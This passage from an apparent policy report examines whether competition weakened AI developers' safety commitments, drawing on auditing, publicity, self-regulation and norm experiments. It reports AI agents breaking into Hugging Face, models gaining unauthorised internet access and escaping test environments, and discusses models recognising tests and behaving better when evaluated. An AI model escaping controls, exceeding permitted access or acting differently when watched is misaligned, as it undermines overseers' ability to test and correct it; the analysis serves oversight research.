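Changes in a developer's promises don't always match changes in how careful it is. So far, Anthropic's 2026 rewrite has mostly changed the wording of its commitments. Williams and Freund found that the company had not lowered any existing safeguards, and that the rewrite seemed to weaken only its commitment to add stronger ones later. Anthropic also began publishing reports that assess the overall risk of its models, including models it uses only internally.

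Anthropic's later edits strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. In July, it replaced its promise to show the complete reports to all regularly cleared staff with a promise to show them to at least 200 employees. The company said its growth made it riskier to share sensitive details widely. The change also means fewer people can notice if something important is missing.

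Anthropic has shown more caution on cybersecurity than its written policy would suggest. The May 2025 policy listed cyberattacks as a capability that the company would keep assessing, and the February 2026 policy dropped them. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But according to the Future of Life Institute, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of unknown software flaws in the first half of 2026, the company judged it too dangerous to release without strong restrictions.

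Military work is a clearer case of both changing together. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, and the institute reports that all four reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defense contracts. Whether this lowered a safety standard depends on one's view of military AI. Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance and lost Defense Department business as a result.

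There is much less evidence about how long or how thoroughly developers test their models. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4 came out in 2023. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that staff and outside testers were getting days for evaluations that had previously taken months. These accounts came from people familiar with the testing, not from records covering every model.

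Testing can take less time without becoming less thorough. OpenAI has automated many of its tests, which lets it test more in a day. The Future of Life Institute ranked the company first for risk assessment in 2026, partly because it used a broader set of tests than its competitors. But automation cannot shorten every test. A trial of whether a model helps novices in a biology laboratory takes as long as the laboratory work, so a developer in a hurry is more likely to skip it than an automated quiz.

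Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to evaluating its models at least every three months. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. It also dropped a requirement for a fixed safety margin between a model's measured ability and the dangerous level, saying that the science was not good enough to determine how large the margin should be. Both explanations are plausible, but we would need to know how many hours staff spent on each evaluation before and after the interval changed to tell whether testing became more thorough or only less frequent.

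### Was competition the cause?

Competition is one of at least five possible causes of these changes, and each should leave a different pattern.

| Explanation | When developers should change | Which developers should change |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | When a rival catches up or relaxes its safeguards | Those with close rivals or thin profits |
| Government policy | Around elections, new laws and legal deadlines | All those under the same government |
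| New evidence about risks | After new test results, towards more or less caution | All those with similar models |
| Promises that were too rigid or too vague | When a promise is about to take effect for the first time | Those with the oldest and most specific promises |
| Incidents | Soon after something goes wrong | Mainly the developer involved |

The best evidence that competition weakened these commitments is what the companies themselves wrote. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do, which would make no sense for a company without rivals. But companies have a reason to blame less careful competitors for their own retreats, because it sounds better than admitting that a promise had become burdensome. Anthropic also did not identify a particular rival's lapse that led to its rewrite.

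Government policy cannot explain the whole change, because Anthropic widened its exception for competitors in October 2024, before the US election that brought in an administration more hostile to AI regulation. The new political climate could still have contributed to the 2026 rewrite, as Anthropic says it did.

Laws have also pushed developers to write more down. The Future of Life Institute found that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But a law that requires developers to keep their published promises could encourage them to promise less. Some companies keep their legal duties in a separate document, which gives them less reason to weaken their voluntary promises to reduce legal risk. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what the law requires, while its *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices that go beyond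 it.

New evidence about risks could explain why OpenAI decided to slow down when Astra approached the Critical level. It explains less well why companies weakened their promises to pause, because they did so while their models were becoming more dangerous. Anthropic complained that the evidence had become ambiguous, but ambiguous evidence of a catastrophic risk could equally have been a reason to promise more.

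The timing of one smaller edit fits the idea that early promises were too rigid. In May 2025, the month it began applying its stricter security standard to its models, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers the standard had to withstand, leaving out employees with extensive access to its systems. The company argued that these insiders added little to the particular risks the standard addressed. Even so, it changed the requirement just before it became binding, and the change did not require any action by a competitor.

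These causes can also reinforce each other. Suppose a promised safeguard needs two more years of research than expected. A developer without rivals can keep its promise by waiting and lose only the income from those two years, but one with rivals may also lose its customers and best researchers. The rigid promise creates the problem, and competition greatly increases what the developer loses by keeping it. As in Gan's model of racing labs, there is then no single correct way to divide the blame between the two.

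Incidents are the most convincing explanation for OpenAI's pauses. The company announced the first about a month after disclosing the break-in at Hugging Face, and began the second after a model gained internet access it should not have had. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to both the breach and Astra nearing the Critical level. Because these came within a few weeks of each other, we can't tell whether a worrying test result would have stopped training without an incident outside the company.

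The list of developers that weakened their commitments is less informative about competition than it seems, because a developer can weaken a promise only if it has made one. If competition were the main cause, we would expect the developers under the most pressure to retreat furthest. The institute instead reports retreats at four of the companies with the highest grades. But it also found that DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published a full safety framework, so they had no comparable promise to withdraw. Counting broken or weakened pledges therefore makes the more ambitious companies look worse than those that never made any.

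Moonshot is a useful exception because it changed its conduct without first retreating from a well-known pledge. It was behind the leading American companies, and in the race models a developer in that position has the most to gain by cutting precautions. Yet it chose to make its model score nine and a half points lower on a test of hacking ability that competitors could see. Chinese regulation or concern for its reputation may have influenced the decision. The company may also have lost very little business, if few of its customers cared about hacking ability.

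## What changes when conduct can be seen and checked

Anyone who downloads Moonshot's model can measure how good it is at hacking, but most of the care a developer takes can't be seen in the product. A customer or rival can use a model for weeks without learning whether its developer spent three months or an afternoon looking for dangerous abilities.

Others can hold a developer to a testing norm only if they know whether it ran a test and whether the test was any good. Suppose companies report only that they "tested for biological risk". One company pays for a laboratory trial with novices, another gives its model a multiple-choice quiz, and both reports are true. The quiz is much cheaper and earns the same credit, so a company under competitive pressure has little reason to keep paying for trials.

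Rivals also have to notice cheating quickly. Otherwise, a firm can still gain by cheating even if it deals with them repeatedly. How soon AI developers notice a rival's lapse depends on the kind of lapse. They see at once if a company releases a model without a test report, but they may never find out if it runs a promised test badly and describes it favorably.

### Auditors who worked for the factory

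An outside auditor can judge the quality of a test, but the company under review often chooses and pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat has had a system like this for heavily polluting factories since 1996. Auditors measured a factory's pollution in three seasons and sent the results to the state regulator.

The formal rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than it cost to take the measurements at most plants, so some auditors presumably made up their numbers.

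*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules. They could no longer pick their auditor and were assigned one at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee high enough to cover real measurements. A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, and auditors knew there was a 20 percent chance of such a check. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

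The agency also repeated readings at some plants still audited under the old rules, and found that auditors there had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as below the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just under the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than very low ones.

Under the new rules, false reports of this kind were 80 percent less likely, which implies they fell to about 6 percent of readings. About six months after the last audit, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old rules, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts.

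Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly on the plants that could not choose or pay them. The reform therefore did more than replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. Gujarat's regulator could also fine or close a plant, and kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest reports might have changed little if nobody had acted on them.

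If each report has an independent 20 percent chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89 percent chance of facing at least one check. At the same rate, a developer that releases four models a year would have only a 59 percent chance of facing a check in a given year. But there are so few leading AI developers that a government could afford to check every major release.

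### Publicity that reaches other firms

Checking one company can change how others behave, if they hear about it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces a year. In 2009, OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications whenever the fines from an inspection passed $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

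*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. A facility with $41,000 in fines is probably much like one with $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If facilities near the first then improve more than facilities near the second, publicity is probably the reason.

After a press release, other facilities in the same industry within 5 kilometers of the one in the news had 73 percent fewer violations. Earlier research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected facility by at most 48 percent. The effect of a press release weakened with distance but reached facilities up to 50 kilometers away, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Workers also suffered fewer injuries.

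Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. An earlier draft (Johnson 2017) gave a conservative figure of at least 40, so the number depends a good deal on how it is calculated. Either figure suggests that publicity takes far fewer resources than inspecting everyone.

*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that publicity led to large improvements at facilities where labor unions were strong and none where unions were weak. This is probably because workers use bad publicity to demand safer conditions, and employers respond only to workers with some bargaining power. The evidence about unions is weaker than the main result because nobody assigned unions to places at random, and areas with strong unions differ in other ways.

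Leading AI researchers can easily find another job, so their employers might respond to publicity as facilities in strongly unionized areas did. Amodei's account of using responsible practices to attract staff fits this idea. But OSHA's press releases named the facility and described what inspectors had found. Other AI developers could learn what went wrong from an anonymous report, but staff and customers would not know which company to blame.

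### What AI developers have to show, and to whom

The table lists the main ways outsiders could learn about developers' conduct by late 2026. Many of the most useful details, however, went only to governments.

| Channel | Who sees the information | When | Who pays for any testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test summaries (California, in force) | Everyone | By the day of release | The developer |
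| Incident reports (California, in force) | The state, then the public in a yearly summary without names | Within 15 days for the state | No testing required |
| Reports on models in internal use (California, in force) | The state | Normally every three months | The developer |
| Incident reports (New York, from January 2027) | The state, then the public in a yearly summary without names from 2028 | Within 72 hours for the state | No testing required, but developers fund the state office |
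| Model reports (EU code of practice) | The European Commission's AI Office | By the time the model enters the EU market | Usually the developer |
| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | The institute and the developer, with some results public | Before and after release | The British government |
| Whistleblowing (California, in force) | State or federal authorities, or managers | When an employee comes forward | No testing involved |

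California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and to what extent outside evaluators took part. If they make an important change to their safety framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

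This makes some lapses visible quickly. A company breaks the law if it releases a powerful new model without a report or quietly drops a promise from its framework. The quality of a test is harder to judge from the developer's own summary. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can accurately describe a weak test. It may also remove trade secrets and security details if it says what kind of information it removed and why.

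The rules on incidents leave a larger gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which generally means one that caused death or injury, or a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than a billion dollars in damage. Deception by a model also counts if the model uses it to escape its developer's controls outside a test and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the public learned about it because OpenAI disclosed it. The state said the incident did not meet the threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

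New York has a shorter deadline but the same definition. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers have 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred. The shorter deadline would not have revealed the Hugging Face break-in any sooner if New York also judged it to be below the threshold. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

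California and New York both keep individual incident reports out of public records. California will publish a yearly summary from January 2027 and New York from 2028. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that rivals can deter a lapse only if they notice it within two releases. If a company releases a model every three months, they have six months to notice. The next summary will come about six months, on average, after an incident at a random point in the year, and it won't name the company. A government can respond much sooner, so these rules help regulators more than they help rivals who want to know whether their own restraint is worthwhile.

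The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. For the most capable models, a company that signs gives the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on risks and safeguards, and brings in independent evaluators unless an exception applies. The public sees at most a summary of the report.

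### Employees who know what happened

Staff can reveal a badly run test that no published summary would expose. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors and senior executives every quarter.

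SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties may therefore not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. SB 53 also doesn't protect telling a journalist, so a whistleblower can alert the state without rivals or the public learning anything. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

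### Who chooses and pays the tester

California does not yet require outside audits of AI developers. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The law that passed only requires developers to describe their approach to outside assessment and how much they used outside assessors, so a company that used none can apparently comply by disclosing that.

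Independent investigators can still depend on the company they are investigating. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI paid for the AI model credits, worth about $400,000, that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but few independent organizations could spend that much on each investigation.

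Two California laws from September 2026 should bring more order to this market. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and the state is due to certify these organizations by 2028. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting covered audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them, fearing that California's rules would conflict with national and international standards.

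Gujarat's experience suggests that certifying auditors may not be enough. Auditors there already needed technical qualifications and regular recertification, and the rules limited how long they could work for one plant. They still falsified many reports when factories chose and paid them. California's registry will include standards for auditors' independence, and its effect will depend largely on whether those standards stop developers from choosing lenient auditors.

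New York's funding rule is closer to the central fund in Gujarat. Large developers must pay a share of the cost of the office that enforces the law, and they can't withhold the money if they dislike its conclusions. But the office's listed duties are mainly to collect and review reports. A similar fund could also pay for testers whom the state assigns to developers, and for surprise checks of the testers' work.

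The UK government funds the AI Security Institute, so the institute does not need developers' money. It tests leading systems before and after release and helps companies strengthen their safeguards, according to the government. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 systems. The institute may still want to stay on good terms with developers, because their cooperation helps it test unreleased models.

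Pressure for stronger checks grew after the break-ins. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On November 18, a state report recommended mandatory independent testing during training, development and release, along with wider incident reporting, though these recommendations are not yet law. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

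*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's SB 53 as a first step. It argues that because companies know most about their own models, the state can let them design their precautions while it collects evidence and checks their claims. The report acknowledges that California still needs better evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. Without these, the state is much less able to verify that companies are doing what it trusts them to do.

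### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a test report when it makes a model available to others. A company that uses a powerful model only for its own research doesn't have to publish one, but it must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't request these summaries. They are normally due every three months, but the company can set another reasonable schedule. In New York, the state office will have to agree to any different schedule.

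If a developer uses a model internally for nine months before releasing it, the first public test report may come nine months after the risks began. Some risks can arise without a release, since an agent can escape during testing. Internal models may also help a company build its next model, so they affect the race while rivals can see little of them. A state inspector with access to the company's systems could shorten the delay without making the model public.

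### Models that recognize a test

Even an honest tester with full access can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently during tests. This matters most for alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, for instance when it has a chance to break a rule.

A model that suspects a test may not act on the suspicion, but the suspicion still makes its good behavior harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of tasks when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of evaluations but only 20 percent of real tasks, it will misbehave in 0.4 percent of evaluations and 8 percent of real tasks. Testers would underestimate the problem by a factor of twenty. If the model were just as suspicious in real tasks, the two rates would be equal.

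Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently when they detected a test, but engineers had designed them to do so. An AI model could learn to recognize tests without anyone at the company intending it. A developer might then publicly misreport its model's safety in good faith, and neither a whistleblower nor a rule against misleading statements would necessarily expose the error.

More realistic tests can help, as can monitoring models in real use, which resembles the unannounced inspections in Gujarat. But testers often judge whether a model suspects a test by reading its written reasoning, which does not always reflect what drives its behavior. If a model mentions tests less often, it may suspect them less or may only have stopped writing its suspicions down. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could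 get worse, including in checks before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident.

If a costly evaluation no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones, safety norms weaken along with safety itself. A company that pays for the evaluation can't prove that its care made any difference, so its managers have a better argument for cutting it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company dropped a useful test or a useless one.

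### Showing care without showing capability

Rivals can also learn from detailed test results how close they are to one another, which in a single race may push the leader to cut its precautions. Reporting the results confidentially to a government reduces this danger, but it also prevents rivals from seeing whether a company was careful.

An auditor could show the public and rival companies whether a company kept its promises about testing without revealing exactly how capable its model was. It could publish the company's name, the tests it promised, whether it completed each one properly, and whether it met its own conditions for release, but give the scores only to the state. The public would then know which company to blame for a lapse.

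Some precautions reveal how capable a model is, however carefully an auditor reports them. A developer that suddenly adds expensive protections against cyberattacks has probably built a model that is good at carrying out such attacks. When OpenAI explained its August slowdown by saying that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, it told its rivals about both its caution and the strength of its next model.

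## Complying if others do, and punishing those who do not

Once people can see how careful developers are, they can follow the example of careful ones and punish careless ones. *Social Norms and Market Behavior* (Riehm, Fugger and colleagues, 2021) tested both responses in an online market with 2,576 people from across Germany.

### Waiting for others

Each version of the market had about 300 buyers and 300 sellers, and each seller held a coupon. If she kept it, UNICEF received 18 euros, enough for 50 doses of measles vaccine. If she sold it, UNICEF received nothing, and she and the buyer shared the 18 euros. Everyone decided just once whether to enter the market, without seeing what others chose.

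In the baseline version, 39 percent of people entered the market. Entry fell to 25 percent when people could choose to stay out only if others did too, and to 33 percent when observers could pay to punish traders.

*Conditional compliance* means following a norm only if enough others follow it. Among the people who had this option, 52 percent stayed out whatever the others did, 24 percent entered whatever the others did, and 23 percent set a threshold. Someone with a threshold of 60 percent stays out if at least 60 percent of the others do. More than half of those who set a threshold chose 50 or 60 percent, so they seem to have wanted to follow the majority.

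Because these decisions depended on one another, the researchers needed a rule to determine who would enter. They looked for a *fixed point*, a share of abstainers consistent with everyone's conditions. They tested shares in steps of 10 percent and took the highest one at which more than that share of people would stay out.

Suppose there are ten people. Five never trade, two always trade, and the other three stay out if at least 50, 60 and 70 percent of the group does, respectively. If 70 percent stay out, all three conditional traders do too, making eight abstainers, or 80 percent. The next step, 80 percent, fails because it requires more than 80 percent to stay out. The rule therefore settles on 70 percent, and only the two people who always trade enter.

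Now suppose that two people never trade and five always do. Even if all three conditional traders stayed out, only half the group would be abstaining, too few for the two with thresholds of 60 and 70 percent. Once those two trade, the share abstaining falls to 30 percent and the third trades as well, so eight people trade. If the last two abstainers also had thresholds of 50 percent, all ten would trade.

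In the German market, 52 percent of people always stayed out, which was enough to meet the threshold of everyone who required 50 percent or less. With those people also staying out, the share of abstainers rose to about 63 percent, which met the 60 percent threshold of others, and so on until 75 percent stayed out. If the shares who always entered and always stayed out had been swapped, the same thresholds would have led at least 70 percent of people to trade.

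AI developers may set higher thresholds than these participants, because they risk losing business as well as breaking a norm. If four developers will each hold back only if all the others do, one refusal means that none of them will. Developers also have no one to collect their conditions and apply them all at once, as the researchers did. Each has to guess what the others will do, and one that is too pessimistic may race against rivals that would have slowed down with it.

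Riehm and colleagues suggest that norms may matter especially in markets for new products, where people are unsure what is acceptable. Their own participants were unsure, rating buying a coupon at 3.6 on average and selling one at 4.0 on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 7 (very immoral).

### Paying to punish

A *sanction* is a penalty that others impose on someone who breaks a norm. In the version with sanctions, each trader had an observer who could spend up to 3 euros on punishment, and each euro spent took 3 euros from the trader. About 86 percent of observers punished, spending 1.78 euros on average, which cost a trader about 5.30 euros. An equal split of the 18 euros gave the buyer and seller 9 euros each, so traders usually still made money. This may explain why entry fell by only six percentage points. Almost all of the drop came from sellers, whose entry rate fell from 40 to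 29 percent.

The experiment made punishment easy. Observers decided in advance whether to punish, and paid only if their trader traded. They did not have to investigate anyone, and traders could not retaliate. Some observers may have punished out of envy, since traders could earn more than them. However, observers who thought trading was immoral were more likely to punish, which suggests that many wanted to enforce a norm.

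In *Market Design and Moral Behavior*, Kirchler, Huber and colleagues (2016) compared the threat of a financial penalty with two gentler remedies, removing people's anonymity and getting them more involved with the good they were trading. The experiment had 739 participants, again with measles vaccines at stake. The threat improved behavior both in a market and when people decided alone. In the market, it reduced trading from the first round, before observers had punished anyone. Greater involvement made no difference. Removing anonymity affected traders differently from people who decided alone, which Kirchler and colleagues attribute to differences in how responsible people felt.

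These experiments suggest that expecting a sanction can be enough to deter violations, but the expected penalty has to be large enough to offset the expected profit. Penalties in real industries are rarely as certain as those in the German market.

### Two industries that policed themselves

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with a program called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. In the program's first decade, they reported on their own progress, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

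King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996 to study Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety program. Members cut their toxic emissions more slowly than non-members, and companies that polluted heavily for their type of business were more likely to join. King and Lenox argue that without explicit sanctions, a company can benefit from the program's reputation while leaving the expensive improvements to others.

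Later studies of the program found mixed results. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that the program reduced accidents by 69 percent. Companies chose whether to join, so both estimates depend on how well the statistics separate the program's effect from other differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. If both are right, one explanation is that companies gained from following the safety codes because accidents stop production and attract investigators, whereas emissions mostly harmed people living nearby.

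American nuclear operators took a stricter approach after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Within a year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the institute sent teams, including staff from other operators, to inspect each plant. It rated the plants and showed the ratings to the chief executives at a private annual meeting, where everyone could see whose plant had done badly.

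Besides embarrassment, nuclear companies faced pressure from their joint insurer, which took INPO's assessments into account, and from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. Peer pressure apparently needed the regulator's backing to work. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to improve enough. In 1987, the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left.

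Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of reactor safety, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. INPO was only partly responsible for this drop, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

| | Responsible Care, first decade | INPO | AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks conduct | The company itself | Visiting teams with staff from other operators | Mostly the company, with some outside evaluators |
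| What a careless member risks | Little | Shame among peers, costlier insurance, closure | Bad publicity, lawsuits, mostly small fines |
| Do members compete for customers? | Yes | Very little | Yes |
| Could one member's disaster hurt the rest? | Yes, through public anger | Yes, through public anger, new rules and shared liability | Yes, and physically in the worst case |

The third row gives a reason to be cautious about copying INPO. In the 1980s, most nuclear operators had regional monopolies, and regulators let them recover reasonable costs from customers. Operators could share safety lessons without helping a competitor, and a careful operator did not lose business to a careless one. INPO therefore shows that an industry can police itself when it has sanctions and little competition, but not that sanctions alone are enough.

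AI developers share the operators' fear that one company's accident could hurt everyone. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has, and compared this to regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside banks.

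### The September calls to slow down

Amodei published that proposal on September 12, 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that leaders of three rival developers endorsed it within nine hours. They did not all commit to the same thing.

| Leader | What he supported | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slower progress, with evaluators inside Anthropic immediately | Common limits would need rivals and government support, and democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over China |
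| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | None stated, but no specific promise either |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slower progress, with the same access for evaluators | Wanted a federal framework but would not wait for one |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's essay | The details "need working through" |

Altman's position was the least conditional in one respect, since he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or a competition-law exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But addressing safety can mean many things, and he did not promise to slow OpenAI by a particular amount.

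Earlier in the year, Anthropic had said that it expected to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. In the German experiment, this would be a threshold close to 100 percent. A 2023 open letter asked every laboratory to pause for six months but gave them no way to check on one another. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused.

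Financial incentives also worked against the September promises. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the national security specialist Connor Martin points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Altman had just postponed OpenAI's offering, citing safety. AI stocks fell that week. Martin thinks the companies saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma.

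### A limit that everyone could measure

If developers agree to hold back, they need a way to check that each of them does. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed *perplexity* as a shared measure (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number means a better model.

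Under this proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measures. No company would pass a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. For example, companies might stop at a perplexity of 5 until they could reliably detect when a model was deceiving them.

On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

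Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offered to collaborate on shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, because OpenAI had published its figures first, a small case of one developer matching another's openness. Both men had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the AI employees' petition for an international effort to pace development.

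But Kaplan doubts that perplexity is enough by itself. It measures a model after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore have very different abilities. Kaplan also warns that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on perplexity would push them to use more reinforcement learning.

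That last problem could make a limit counterproductive. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in August because of how its agents had behaved. If a limit on perplexity led companies to do more reinforcement learning, they could all keep their promises while building more capable agents. A better limit would probably combine several measures, including tests of finished models, but companies would then have more to argue about.

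On November 9, governments and companies had signed a broader declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The declaration set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

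### What the companies did next

Some developers took steps that did not depend on others. OpenAI began its second pause eight days after Altman's endorsement, though an incident with a research model prompted the pause. Amodei wrote that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

Competition can also make verification harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers. That concern is reasonable, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust METR's judgment instead of checking the evidence.

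Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay, but the company's release schedule did not slow down. Two months later, on November 18, it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Hassabis's endorsement did not produce visible restraint, so a conditional developer watching Google would have had little reason to think that its own condition had been met. The releases do not prove that Google broke a promise, because Hassabis had not accepted a limit. Google may also have trained some of the models before September, and a company can release many models while its most capable one improves slowly.

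The White House did not give developers the assurance that their competitors would comply. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu sums up the terms of the accord that six companies signed in September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By early December, developers were still exchanging proposals for a common limit.

### Could developers legally agree to slow down?

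Competition law can prevent the agreement wanted by a developer that will comply only if others do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some agreements automatically, including many in which competitors jointly limit what they produce. A court could treat a joint pause the same way, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell a product.

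The danger depends on the form of the agreement. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions of this scheme:

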